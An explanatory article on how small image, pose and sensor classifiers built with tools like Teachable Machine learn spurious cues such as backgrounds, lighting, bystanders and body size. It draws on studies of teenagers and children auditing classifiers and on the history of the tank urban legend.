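# Small image, pose and sensor classifiers that rely on background, lighting or body size

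## How a small classifier is built and how it can be right for the wrong reason

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photo or a second of readings from a wrist sensor, to one of a fixed set of classes. To build one, a person collects examples and labels each with the class they believe is correct, rather than writing out a rule by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers mostly match the labels. Small classifiers learn from a few dozen or a few hundred examples, often collected in one afternoon, in one room, from whoever was available.

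A small classifier can score well in its builder's tests while relying on something the builder never meant it to use, such as the wall behind the person, the lighting, the number of people in view or the wearer's height. A classifier like this is right for the wrong reason, and it may fail when the wall or the lighting changes.

### From a photo, a pose or a movement to a class

Teachable Machine, a free browser tool from Google, illustrates how a small classifier is built. The user records examples with a webcam, presses a button to train, and tries the result at once. According to Google's *Teachable Machine 2.0 makes AI easier for everyone*, the second version handles images, sounds and poses, and trains entirely in the browser. Chen, Pitaru and colleagues (2020), in *Teachable Machine*, counted over 182,000 users and 125,000 classifiers. Ohio State University's *Explore Machine Learning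 with Google Teachable Machine* (2026) recommends the tool to students as a first hands-on exercise.

A small image classifier starts from a pretrained network, which someone else has already trained on a large general dataset. Google's *TensorFlow.js*, a tutorial that rebuilds Teachable Machine from scratch, uses MobileNet, which learned from millions of labelled photos to tell apart 1,000 kinds of object. The builder removes MobileNet's last layers, which name the object. The remaining layers turn any picture into a list of 1,024 numbers. The builder freezes them and adds a small new layer on top, and training changes only the new layer. In the tutorial, that layer has 128 units and one output per class, or about 131,000 adjustable numbers for two classes. That is tiny by current standards, and training takes seconds.

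While the user holds down a button, the program keeps storing webcam frames and labels each with that button's class. It shrinks every frame to 224 by 224 pixels and passes the whole image through MobileNet, including any wall or window behind the person. Nothing in the procedure marks the person as the part that matters. Google Design's *Designing (and Learning From) a Teachable Machine* points out that the classifier works on one still image at a time, so it receives no motion. To the classifier, a "kick" is a picture of a raised leg together with everything else in the shot. The output is a confidence for each class, and the confidences add up to 100%, so there is always a leading answer, even for a picture that belongs to no class.

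A pose classifier works on keypoints, which are joint positions that another program has estimated from the image. *Real-time Human Pose Estimation in the Browser with TensorFlow.js* (Oved, 2018) describes PoseNet, the estimator that Teachable Machine uses. PoseNet lays a coarse grid over the picture (15 by 15 squares for an image 225 pixels wide) and scores every square for each of 17 keypoints, such as the nose and the left knee, producing 17 "heatmaps". For each keypoint, it takes the square with the highest score, multiplies its grid position by the grid spacing (16 pixels here), and adds a small correction that the network also supplies. The output for each keypoint is an x coordinate, a y coordinate and a confidence between 0 and 1. A TensorFlow tutorial on recognising yoga poses, which uses a newer estimator called MoveNet, feeds the classifier these three numbers for each keypoint.

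A pose classifier that works from a list of joints does not receive the background's colour and texture directly. But the raw coordinates still show where in the frame the person stood and how large the person appeared, unless the builder centres and rescales them. The confidence values can also vary with light and clothing. Teachable Machine's pose library, documented in jsDelivr's *@teachablemachine/pose*, uses the keypoints only to draw the skeleton on the screen. Its classifier takes PoseNet's raw output, joined into one long list. If that list contains the heatmaps that Oved describes, it holds a score for every square of the picture, so a second person at the edge of the view changes the classifier's input even when the skeleton on the screen does not move.

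Sensor classifiers work without a camera. An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes many times a second, and the program cuts the readings into short windows, each of which counts as one example. The Micro:bit Educational Foundation (2024) launched CreateAI, a free web-based tool of this kind for schools. It learns from the movements of a pocket-sized circuit board that pupils can strap to a wrist or an ankle, and the board can then run the trained classifier. In the foundation's user guide, *micro:bit CreateAI*, a window lasts one second, three windows per action are enough to start training, and the program reduces each window to statistics such as averages and range. *DSP*, a more technical tutorial on preparing sensor signals, uses two-second windows at 62.5 readings a second. With three axes, each window contains 375 numbers, which an earlier version of the software reduced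 to 33.

These summaries, too, reflect more than the movement. An accelerometer registers gravity, so the average on each axis depends on which way up the device is. The foundation therefore advises users to record with the device in several orientations or keep it in one, and to collect samples from more people, because people do the same action differently.

### What a test score measures

A classifier could memorise its examples, so its score on them means little. Builders therefore train it on some of the examples, called the training set, and score it on the rest, called the held-out test set. Teachable Machine makes this split automatically. According to the tool's own explanation, quoted in the forum thread *Questions about Teachable Machine*, 85% of the samples go into the training set and 15% into the test set. The tool picks the 15% at random, according to a teaching module from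 the University of Florida.

The weakness of this random split is that the same people and places appear in both the training and test data. With webcam frames, a test picture can be almost a copy of a training picture taken a fraction of a second earlier or later. Sensor windows overlap too. In the *DSP* tutorial, the window moves forward by 80 milliseconds at a time, so neighbouring windows share 96% of their readings, and a ten-second recording yields about a hundred windows. Teachable Machine's explanation calls the test data "never-before-seen", but only the individual frames are new, because the model has already trained on other frames from the same room.

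The remedy is to divide the data by something larger than the single example. A session is one occasion of recording, with one person, one place and one set-up, and at the least a whole session should stay on one side. Two stricter kinds of test recur throughout the research on this problem:

- A **split by person or place** divides the examples so that every person, or every place, in the test set is absent from training.
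- An **out-of-distribution test** uses inputs that differ from the training data in a known way, such as a new room or a different lamp. A split by place is one example.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a useful test must differ clearly from the training data and have a well-defined correct answer. White noise meets the first condition but not the second, because it contains nothing to recognise. Their third condition, that the test be hard for current models, suits research benchmarks better than school projects.

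### Shortcuts, and the ladder of rules

The vocabulary for what goes wrong is short:

- A **cue** is any property of the input that a classifier can use to choose a class.
- The **intended cue** is the property the builder wants it to use, such as the movement of the arm.
- A **spurious cue** goes with the label in the training data but not in general, such as the wall behind the person.
- A **shortcut** is a learned rule that uses a spurious cue. It works on data like the training data and fails elsewhere.

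Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that scores well on the usual tests but fails under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. They include shortcuts in a ranking of rules, which they illustrate with a toy task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right.

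1. At the bottom are all possible rules, most of them useless. "Star if there is a white pixel" fails at once, because both shapes contain white pixels.
2. Some rules fit the training set. Among them are rules that fit nothing else, because they rest on accidents of the particular training pictures. This is overfitting, and an ordinary held-out test exposes it.
3. Fewer rules also pass a held-out test drawn at random from the same data. For the stars and moons there are at least three: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller.
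4. The intended solution, which here is shape, also survives when the objects move or change size.

Position and pixel count reach only the third rung, which makes them shortcuts. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network on the task, it learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the old layout but no better than random guessing once the shapes moved. This is hard to call a malfunction, because the training pictures fit the position rule and the shape rule equally well, and only human expectation makes one of them correct. The network's design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, the type usually used for images, could not have taken this shortcut.

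A method can also be right for the wrong reason in tasks without images. *Artificial Intelligence Takes Shortcuts Too* (Weiss, Har-Shalom and Shifman, 2025) gives four arithmetic problems in which the task is to decide which side is larger. In all four, the left side is smaller exactly when it has three numbers. Counting the numbers therefore answers all four correctly, but it doesn't work on most other problems of this kind.

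Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, put the same thought into symbols. Divide the input x into a core part c and a spurious part s, and let y be the label. Training data carry the risk of a shortcut when

P_train(c | y) = P_test(c | y), but P_train(s | y) ≠ P_test(s | y).

A kick looks the same in both sets, but the places where people kick have changed. Barsbey and colleagues also use ρ for the share of examples in which the spurious cue points to the wrong class. Knowing ρ makes it easy to work out how a classifier that relies only on that cue will score.

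### Kicks in the corridor

Suppose someone films 20 kicks and 20 punches. The corridor was free during the kicks, so 18 of the kick clips show the corridor and 2 show a classroom. Of the punch clips, 18 show the classroom and 2 show the corridor. A rule that labels every corridor clip a kick and every other clip a punch gets 36 of the 40 clips right, even though it ignores arms and legs.

Four of the 40 clips break the pairing of move and place, so ρ is 0.1. Because the rule is right whenever the pairing holds, it scores 1 − ρ on any set of clips from these two places.

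| Test clips | ρ | Score of "corridor means kick" |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of the original clips | about 0.1 | about 90% |
| Each move equally often in each place | 0.5 | 50% |
| Pairing reversed: 18 of 20 kicks in the classroom, 18 of 20 punches in the corridor | 0.9 | 10% |

Barsbey and colleagues chose the first two proportions, 0.1 for training and 0.5 for testing, when they reran the star and moon task.

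The 90% is an average, and with so few clips the score on any one held-out set can be higher by chance. Holding out 15% of the 40 clips gives a test set of 6. The chance that it contains none of the four exceptions is slightly more than one half, and in that case the corridor rule scores 100%. A real classifier might also use the corridor for most clips and memorise the exceptions in its training set. It would then score 100% on the training set and still average about 90% on held-out clips, so neither score would give the builder a reason to look further.

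Filming both moves in a third room, such as a gymnasium, would only partly expose the problem. The rule answers "punch" every time there and gets half the clips right, but a classifier that does use the legs might also get half right if it cannot cope with the gymnasium's light. The reversed pairing is more informative because a score of 10% is far below chance, and only a rule that points to the wrong move would produce it.

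### Three explanations for a failure on new input

A shortcut is only one possible reason for a bad result in a new setting. Another is a **coverage gap**, where the input is unlike anything in training, but the unusual property had no link with any label. A third is an **upstream failure**, where an earlier stage, such as the program that locates the joints, goes wrong and passes bad input to a classifier that may itself be sound.

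A pose classifier for kicks and punches might work well until a second person walks into view. Perhaps a friend held the pad during the kicks in the training data, and nobody stood by during the punches. If so, the classifier has learned to use the presence of a second person as a shortcut for "kick". It should then label punches with a bystander as "kick" and solitary kicks as "punch", but still get kicks with a bystander right. In a test where only the punches have a bystander, its score should fall below chance.

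Or perhaps every training clip showed one person alone, so nothing in the labels connects a bystander with either move. Errors should then appear whenever a bystander does, and the classifier should handle kicks filmed alone as well as punches filmed alone. Its wrong answers are more or less accidental, and it may even call everything "punch". With equal numbers of each move, though, the score should drift towards 50%, with no particular reason to fall far below.

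The joint finder may also be at fault. Oved warns that PoseNet's faster single-person method will probably merge two people who appear in the same picture, for example by assigning one person's left arm and the other's right knee to the same pose. If the joint finder is the cause, errors should occur when the skeleton is wrong, whatever the move, and disappear when it is right. This is the easiest explanation to check, because the keypoints can be drawn on the screen. The check is weaker in Teachable Machine, because its classifier does not take the drawn keypoints as input.

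Confidence is a poor guide for telling these apart. In Google Design's example of a coverage gap, a classifier has low confidence about a toy cat held halfway out of the frame because its training pictures showed the cat fully in or fully out. But Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that label abstract patterns "guitar" with high confidence, so unfamiliar input does not reliably lower confidence.

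A single error usually has more than one possible explanation. In an exercise from the University of Texas at Austin, students build a dataset, train a classifier on it and test it on two pictures from a public source, such as an internet image search. The classifier labels one cup correctly, but with lower probability than before, and labels another as a book. The exercise suggests that the training cups had no logo or a different background. A missing logo would be a coverage gap, meaning that the training data didn't include cups like this one. The background could also be a coverage gap, or it could be a shortcut if the training books were photographed against a similar background and the classifier learned to associate it with books. One picture isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but testing a cup from the training set against the new background would help.

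The division is an aid to analysis, and the categories overlap. Geirhos and colleagues do not make this division, and a loose reading of their definition covers almost any classifier that passes a random split and fails in a new room. One kind of failure can also cause another. The TensorFlow yoga tutorial keeps a training picture only if MoveNet gives every keypoint a confidence of at least 0.1. In the run printed with the tutorial, 33 of the 200 computer-generated pictures of the chair pose failed this test, and 26 of those 33 showed the same figure. MoveNet's low confidence therefore removed many pictures of one figure from the chair class, which may leave the classifier with a coverage gap for that figure. If the other classes kept more of her pictures, her body could also begin to act as a spurious cue.

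Still, knowing whether the fault lies in the skeletons or in what the classifier has learned avoids wasted effort. In *Pretrained tensorflow js yoga pose classifier model*, tim_tensor asked about using Teachable Machine for yoga, and the reply advised against PoseNet and recommended the newer estimators MoveNet or BlazePose. That advice is sensible if the skeletons are wrong, but a better skeleton may not help if the classifier has learned to associate a bystander with "kick".

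## Classifiers built and tested by teenagers, children and other beginners

Two teenagers built a game much like the imaginary pose classifier for kicks and punches, and it worked well only when the player was alone in view. *Youth as Peer Auditors* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024) describes the two-week workshop where they made it. Thirteen participants aged 14 and 15 built classifiers and then looked for faults in each other's. They found many faults, which were much harder to explain than to find.

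### A workshop with peer audits

The workshop took place at a science centre in the north-eastern United States. Eleven of the 13 participants had some experience of computing, but none had taken a course on machine learning. In the first week they learned to program the micro:bit, the small circuit board that CreateAI also uses, and to sew circuits with conductive thread. They trained image, sound and pose classifiers with Teachable Machine and with ml5.js, a JavaScript library for beginners, and used a similar tool for sensor data. The classifiers sent their results over Bluetooth to the micro:bit, which could then play music, for example.

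For the testing, the researchers adapted algorithm auditing, a method that experts use on systems whose workings they cannot inspect, such as search engines. An auditor tries many inputs, records the outputs and draws conclusions about the system as a whole. The workshop's version had four steps:

1. The builders wrote a factsheet that stated the project's purpose and its classes.
2. Other participants tried the project and entered each attempt in a table, with the class they expected and the class they got.
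3. Every five minutes new auditors took over, until everyone had tried every project except their own.
4. The auditors read through all the entries and wrote a report on what worked, what did not and what the builders could do next.

The participants went through these steps twice, first with practice image classifiers and then, in the second week, with their final projects.

Changing the auditors so often brings in new bodies, clothes and habits, which a builder testing alone cannot do. But two auditors differ in many ways at once, so when a project fails for one of them, the builder cannot tell from that failure alone which difference matters, and five minutes leaves little time to find out.

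### Three projects and what may explain their failures

Morales-Navarro and colleagues describe three of the final projects, using pseudonyms for the participants. Andrés fixed a micro:bit to a glove and trained a classifier on its accelerometer readings to recognise basketball moves. The auditors found that it constantly misclassified moves by users six feet (183 cm) or taller. Iván and Walter made a fighting game that players controlled with kicks, uppercuts and "superman punches". It worked well only against plain white walls and with one person in the frame. Jackie Star and Emily's drawing game showed a shape for the player to copy and used an image classifier to check the drawing. Among other problems, it did badly with squares that had rounded corners.

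Morales-Navarro and colleagues did not test what caused any of these failures. They were studying what the teenagers learned, and they mention the projects only as illustrations, without error counts or details of the training data. In a later paper, *Learning About Algorithm Auditing in Five Steps* (2025), Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues acknowledge that youth audits up to then had mostly relied on one or two observations. We can therefore only ask which explanation best fits each failure.

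**The glove.** A coverage gap seems the likeliest explanation. When an arm swings around the shoulder, the acceleration towards the shoulder is

a = ω²r,

where ω is the speed of rotation and r is the distance from the shoulder to the sensor. If r grows from 60 to 69 centimetres and the arm turns just as fast, the acceleration rises by 15%. A tall player can therefore make the same move as a short one and produce different readings. If Andrés recorded every move himself, his height was the same in all classes and could not help the classifier to tell them apart, but the classifier also had no examples from anyone taller.

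Height could have become a shortcut if, for example, a tall friend had recorded all the slam dunks. The classifier should then tend to mistake tall players' other moves for dunks. Hand size could also affect the sensor readings, because a glove that sits differently on a larger hand turns the sensor. The paper does not report who recorded the training data or how many tall people tried the glove. There were probably few tall people among the 14- and 15-year-olds, and they may also have differed in strength or basketball experience. Larger studies of body-worn sensors give better evidence of how the wearer's size affects results.

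For the fighting game, the answer depends on which program located the joints. Morales-Navarro and colleagues name the workshop's tools, Teachable Machine and ml5.js, but not the one that Iván and Walter used. Both can use PoseNet, the joint finder behind Teachable Machine's pose classifiers. The ml5.js documentation page *PoseNet* describes a single-person and a multi-person version.

A second person can cause problems in both versions. The single-person version may merge the two bodies into one skeleton, as Oved warns. The multi-person version is slightly slower and, according to Harvard Graduate School of Education's *PoseNet*, returns a separate set of keypoints for each person. The builder's code must then choose which set to classify, and if it takes the first on the list, it may classify a bystander.

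An upstream failure is therefore the simplest explanation for the trouble with a second person. It could also explain the white wall, if furniture or posters led PoseNet to misplace the joints. But Morales-Navarro and colleagues write that the game "recognized and classified poses", so it may not have used keypoints at all. An ordinary image classifier would take in the wall directly, and if all the training pictures had the same white wall, any other background would be a coverage gap. Nothing in the description suggests that the wall or a second person was associated with a particular move, which a shortcut would require.

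The auditors' tables paired the expected class with the actual one, but the paper does not reproduce them. Errors concentrated on a single move would have suggested a shortcut.

The drawing game seems to have a mild gap in its training data, since the training squares were presumably all neatly drawn. Sharp corners are a large part of what defines a square, so a classifier that relies on them is using something close to the intended cue. Whether a "curvy" square should count as a square is debatable, and the builders would have to decide that before they could call the classifier's answer wrong. If they want it to count, they need some curvy squares in the training set.

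### Interviews with deliberately faulty classifiers

Nobody knew the true cause in these projects, but the researchers also ran interviews using image classifiers with faults they had built in themselves. They interviewed the participants in pairs, a week before the workshop and again on its last day, for an average of 23 minutes. Each time, the pair tried two of these classifiers and explained what they saw. The researchers then showed them the training pictures and asked again.

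One of the four classifiers sorted drawing tools, and its training data contained a clear spurious cue. Every picture of a pencil included a hand, and no picture of any other tool did, so the classifier labelled markers and paintbrushes as pencils when someone was holding them. All the rabbits in the pet classifier's training data were white, and it labelled a brown rabbit as a cat. The berry classifier was trained on strawberries of every shape, size and colour but on only a few, very similar pictures of blueberries and blackberries, and it labelled a blackberry as a strawberry. The fourth classifier sorted sea animals. One participant, Lou, noticed that it labelled every close-up as a shark, and another, Richard, saw in the data that all the shark pictures were taken from the same angle.

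Morales-Navarro and colleagues call the rabbits a case of overfitting. If the classifier gets a brown rabbit wrong, the cause could simply be a coverage gap, since it had never seen one. But a participant named Luke explained that a white cat "goes to the bunny" because all the bunnies in the pictures were white. This suggests that whiteness was acting as a shortcut, in the same way that a hand led a classifier to label a marker as a pencil. Testing only rabbits would not have revealed the shortcut.

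| In the interviews | Before the workshop | After |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who named any bias in the faulty classifiers | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Participants who named a bias of context or location | 5 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Participants who traced a problem to the context of the training pictures | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Possible faults in data or model design, average per participant | 6.9 | 12.8 |

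The number of separate remarks about bias in the classifiers fell from 131 to 92 after the workshop, but those about context or location rose from 11 to 36. Participants were evidently quicker to look at what surrounded the object, which is the habit a builder needs to catch a spurious cue.

It is uncertain how much of this the audits caused. The researchers acknowledge that they had no comparison group that built classifiers without auditing any. They also interviewed people in pairs, so one participant's discovery could prompt the other's, and the 12 of 13 participants did not necessarily make 12 independent discoveries. A third problem, which may be more serious, is that the two rounds of interviews may have used different classifiers. In the examples the paper dates, the pet classifier appears in the first round, and the drawing tools and sea animals appear in the second. If the classifiers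 did differ, the second round had more faults of context to find, such as a hand beside every pencil, whereas the colour of a rabbit is not a fault of context. Some of the rise from 5 to 12 may therefore come from the change of material.

### What beginners vary when they take training photos

Most beginners have no one to audit their classifier, and what it learns depends on the photos they think of taking. *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studied this with 100 adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Only one claimed extensive knowledge of machine learning.

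Each participant chose three similar objects at home, such as three spice jars, and took 30 phone photos of each. A pretrained network with a new last layer learned from the 90 photos. The participant then tested it with 15 new photos, trained it again from scratch with another 90, and tested it again. The researchers asked for a classifier that would work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone" and promised a bonus for passing a secret robustness test, but there was no such test and they only checked that the photos were usable. They collected 22,500 photos across all the rounds, including a trial before any training.

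| What participants varied for at least one object | First training set (90 photos) | First test (15 photos) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the object in the frame | 65 | 57 |
| Side, angle or position | 63 | 49 |
| Background | 39 | 21 |
| Lighting | 19 | 6 |
| Nothing | 23 | 30 |

Most people walked around the object and moved closer or further away, but fewer than half moved it to a different background. They varied lighting least, and mostly as a by-product of changing rooms. Only 4 of the 100 varied the light in the same place. Eleven covered all four kinds of variation. Beginners were therefore least likely to vary backgrounds and lighting, which are common spurious cues.

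The test photos were more uniform than the training photos. A test of only 15 photos leaves less room for variety, but 30 participants varied nothing at all, so their tests did little more than repeat the training. Participants who said afterwards that they would change nothing had classifiers with an average F-score of 0.98 on their own test photos. The F-score combines two kinds of error, and 1 is the best possible score. Their satisfaction was understandable, but the score depends as much on the photos they chose as on the classifier.

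Varying the background for only some classes can still leave a classifier relying on it. Hong and colleagues found that 47 participants varied something for one or two of their objects but not for all three, and in 10 cases it was the background. Suppose someone photographs the cumin in four rooms and the curry only on the stove. Most of the training photos that show the stove are then labelled "curry". Backgrounds therefore need to vary for every class.

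Only two participants mentioned the importance of the background when Hong and colleagues asked what they would do differently. One suspected the classifier had confused curry with cumin because the black stove behind the curry looked like the cumin's black cap. That would be a slightly different fault, in which the background resembles part of another object. Others held beliefs that could distract them from the problem. Several assumed the classifier could read the label on the packet, and a few thought good training meant taking nearly the same picture repeatedly.

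### Coats, hands and tablecloths

Beginners find spurious cues when someone else uses their classifier or when they see it fail in a way that calls for an explanation. Some of their findings are better supported than any in the peer audits, because the beginners changed one thing and saw the classifier's output change.

Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children*, worked with 14 children aged 7 to 13 in two sessions, in 2018 and 2019. The children used the first version of Teachable Machine to tell origami shapes apart, then swapped classifiers with a partner. This version shows a live confidence for each of its three classes, so children could move an object or their own head and see the effect at once.

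Beginners' own faces and clothes often got into their training pictures. Ben trained his classifier with his face in view, and when Alan tried it with a paper flower, it gave the right answer only while Alan held the flower to his forehead. Kevin wore a blue coat while training, and the coat itself triggered the class for his blue origami. He restarted the class eight times. He also bent down to keep himself out of the picture, but this let in more of the background, which created a new problem, according to Dwivedi and colleagues. When an adult later asked about the remaining errors, Kevin blamed white light and suggested that the app should cancel it out.

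Alan's own classifier was the case most similar to the fighting game. It kept giving the same answer after he had left the frame, and an adult pointed out that another child, Denny, had been in the background during training, wearing a colourful tie-dye shirt. Alan then noticed that the confidence went to 100% whenever someone else was in the background. This is better evidence for a shortcut than the auditors' remark about Iván and Walter's game, because an image classifier has no joint finder that could mix up two bodies, and the bystander was what changed in Alan's observation. The observation was still informal, and an adult had offered the explanation first.

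*Co-ML* (Tseng, Davidson and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar fault, caused by hands, at a summer camp. The participants used Co-ML, a tablet app from Apple in which several people take photos for one shared dataset. Eighteen participants aged 15 to 18 worked in six teams of three, and each team collected about 1,000 training images on average. One team built a classifier for six foods and drinks. At first only one member had included a hand in the photos, and only for the oranges, so the classifier labelled anything that someone held as an orange. This is the pencil fault from the interviews, but unplanned. The team then added pictures of hands to every class.

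Dividing the work by class makes such accidents more likely, because each class's pictures then reflect one person's habits. In a second team, one member photographed avocados in her hand, while the others photographed onions and tomatoes without hands. She noticed the difference in time when she looked through the shared pictures, and the team added hands to the onion and tomato pictures.

Two other teams did not confirm their suspicions. One found that its classifier mistook a pothos, a leafy houseplant, for a succulent when the camera pointed down at it. The team wondered whether the visible soil was the cue and added more pictures of the pothos with soil. The classifier then mistook a succulent for a pothos. A soil cue would explain the reversal, since the new pictures linked soil with the pothos. But the large number of new pothos pictures could also have made the classifier more likely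 to give that answer, regardless of the soil.

The other team was sorting clothes by brand and had photographed some from a laptop screen. It suspected that the classifier had linked the screen's reflections to one brand, and removed about 20 pictures. Its final classifier was right on only 51% of its test pictures, the lowest score of the six teams, so the reflections caused at most some of the errors.

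Tseng, King Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Model Building with Families Using Co-ML*, gave the Co-ML app to three families for two hours each. One family trained a classifier on a packet of spaghetti, a jar of sauce, a pot and a spoon, nearly all photographed on the same brightly patterned tablecloth. The classifier kept labelling the spaghetti as a spoon. An 11-year-old boy pointed the camera at the bare tablecloth, and the classifier again answered "spoon". He reasoned that the spoon was the thinnest object, so its pictures showed the most tablecloth.

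If he was right, a background can act as a cue even when it appears in every class, as long as some classes show more of it. The white wall in the fighting game might also help an image classifier tell the moves apart, even though it is behind every move, because a kick and an uppercut cover different parts of it.

The answer "spoon" for the bare tablecloth is weak evidence by itself, because the classifier had to give one of four answers and had perhaps a one in four chance of outputting "spoon" anyway. A second observation also fits the boy's idea. As his father moved the tablet back from the spaghetti, the answer switched to "spoon" when the whole packet and more of the surroundings came into view. But the training set had few pictures of the whole packet, and one spaghetti picture had a spoon at its edge.

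The family addressed all of this at once. The boy added 23 pictures of the whole packet, his brother deleted 28 poor ones, and their father took more pictures of the spoon. In the app's testing game, the average confidence for spaghetti rose from 0% to 68%, but the total score fell slightly and the classifier now misidentified the pot as a spoon. Because the family made these changes together, it is impossible to tell which one helped. Another family ran a more controlled test, holding its objects against a bright yellow hoodie to see whether the background colour mattered.

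### Changing the test instead of the classifier

After finding a failure, a beginner can repair the classifier or avoid the situation in which it fails. In a 2019 study by Zimmermann-Niefield and colleagues, some young people who built classifiers for athletic moves avoided the situation. According to Morales-Navarro and colleagues, they found cases where the classifier went wrong and then changed how they tested it. In a 2020 follow-up, young people rarely tested unless the researchers asked them to, and some thought that testing by itself would improve the classifier. Hong and colleagues quote the 2019 study's conclusion that the models "appeared to have high reliability but questionable validity". A classifier that relies on the wall in the background can give very consistent results as long as the wall stays the same.

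Hong and colleagues saw a possible sign of the same thing. Fewer participants varied the background in the second round of training than in the first, although the instructions still promised money for a more robust classifier. The researchers suspect that participants were making their training photos more like their test photos to raise the score. The evidence is weak. Of the 25 photo properties they coded, this was the only one that changed significantly between rounds (p = 0.037), and chance alone would produce about one such result in that many comparisons. The average F-score also barely changed, from 0.746 in the first round to 0.749 in the second.

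In the study by Dwivedi and colleagues, John trained his origami classifier with his face in view, and its answers wavered when an adult tried it. He solved this by covering the camera completely with coloured stickers. The classifier then worked for anyone and in any room, but it could recognise only colours and no longer origami. Other children learned to choose very distinct objects or to hold them so close to the camera that no background was visible.

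A classifier that works only for close-ups, or only against a white wall, may be adequate if the builder states that limit and users keep to it. Iván and Walter, for example, could have put "play alone, in front of a white wall" on their factsheet. If a builder tests a classifier only under such conditions but doesn't limit the claim to them, the next user has no way of knowing that it may fail elsewhere.

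Co-ML makes it a little harder to quietly avoid a classifier's failures. It saves the photos people take in its main test mode and scores them again after every round of training, so a photo the classifier got wrong stays in view until the classifier gets it right or someone deletes it. The camp teams trained their classifiers between 17 and 75 times each, but they took most of the training and test pictures in the same classroom, although they used coloured cloths as backdrops and some added pictures from the internet. The 89% score that two of the teams reached therefore mainly measures how well their classifiers worked in that classroom.

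### Larger audits by teenagers since 2024

Researchers studying youth auditing have since tried to gather more evidence than a single odd observation. The 2025 paper by Morales-Navarro and colleagues divides an audit into five steps: state a hypothesis, choose the inputs, run them, analyse the results and report them. Teenagers in an earlier workshop had tried about five pictures. This time the researchers asked for at least 30 and had participants arrange them on a grid with a different property along each side, which makes missing combinations easy to see.

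The paper follows one pair, Ishmael and Ziyi, who audited a TikTok filter that other participants had designed to give people red hair and red clothes. They suspected that it also made everyone look female. They collected 33 pictures, sorted them by gender and hair length, and judged that every output looked female. They were less careful with arithmetic, as the shares they recorded for male, female and non-binary people in the inputs add up to 120%. The researchers chose this pair for the quality of its work, so the example shows what participants could do but not how well they typically did.

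*Algorithm Auditing as a Method for Teens to Deconstruct Biases*, a conference paper from April 2026, describes a much larger audit, in which 14 teenagers used a shared spreadsheet to record 1,200 tests of the image-generating model behind such filters. The researchers checked the teenagers' findings and concluded that the workshop's design can lead to credible results. In the 2024 workshop, nobody checked whether the auditors' explanations were right.

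These newer audits examine companies' image generators and search tools, so they add no new cases of small classifiers, but their methods would apply to small classifiers too. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 to find problems in an image generator, an image search and a search bar's suggestions. The researchers also tested a tool that shows two prompts' results side by side, and encouraged the teenagers to change only one detail, as in "boy with a bow" and "girl with a bow". An equivalent test for the fighting game would be to repeat the same kick in front of the same wall, first alone and then with a friend in view.

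## Lighting as a cue: the tank story and the documented cases

When Hong and colleagues asked beginners to photograph household objects, the beginners varied lighting least of all. The best-known warning against that habit is a story about tanks. In the usual version, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. Researchers took 100 photos with tanks and 100 without, trained the network on half of each group and tested it on the rest, and it got every test photo right. The Pentagon then tried it on new photos, and it did no better than chance. Someone noticed that the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny days. The network had learned to recognise the weather, and the test couldn't reveal this because the test photos came from the same days as the training photos.

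### Did it happen?

Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that it probably never happened. Almost every detail changes between versions, as these five show.

| Told in | Light in the photos | How the fault came out |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Tanks on a sunny day, empty woods on a cloudy day | New pictures of the same woods |
| 1998 | Tanks on a cloudy day, empty woods on a sunny day | A further set of photos for the Pentagon |
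| 2007 | NATO tanks in Arizona sunshine, Warsaw Pact tanks on grey winter days | A failed demonstration for the military |
| 2011 | Two rolls of film, developed differently | Unexplained, but within a few hours |
| 2012 | Tanks in the morning, empty range after lunch | The network answered "tank" when a dune hid the tank completely |

The story's date also varies, from the 1960s to the 1980s to the 1991 Gulf War. One person remembered a version about pigeons that they heard in 1984.

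No version of the tank story leads back to a first-hand account. Writers who give a source usually cite a recent one, such as Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI who published the story twice in 1992. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman (2015) noticed that Dreyfus called it a "legend" in an article but dropped that word in his book. Kaufman also found it suspicious that the story lets listeners feel superior to experts, and that nobody from the supposed project had come forward to correct it.

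The tank story most likely began with a comment from the audience at a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin emailed the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who posted the email in the LessWrong thread *machine learning and unintended consequences*. Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker showed how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin remarked afterwards that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one. He suggested that the network might merely have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, though he did not claim in the email that anyone had checked.

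Branwen thinks the speakers may have been Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, who worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs and published a paper in 1964. In this account, people repeated Fredkin's question until they were telling it as fact, and later tellers invented the missing details. The researchers had little chance to object. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and he mentioned no failure.

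Kanal and Randall's method may even have ruled out the mistake. They processed their photos with a Laplacian, an operation that compares each pixel with its neighbours. In its simplest form it is

L = (sum of the four neighbouring pixels) − 4 × (the pixel itself).

If the whole photo brightens by c, both terms rise by 4c and L stays the same, so a network that receives only L cannot use overall brightness. It could still use the edges of shadows, which are sharper on a sunny day, although Branwen thinks the photos were taken in similar lighting conditions.

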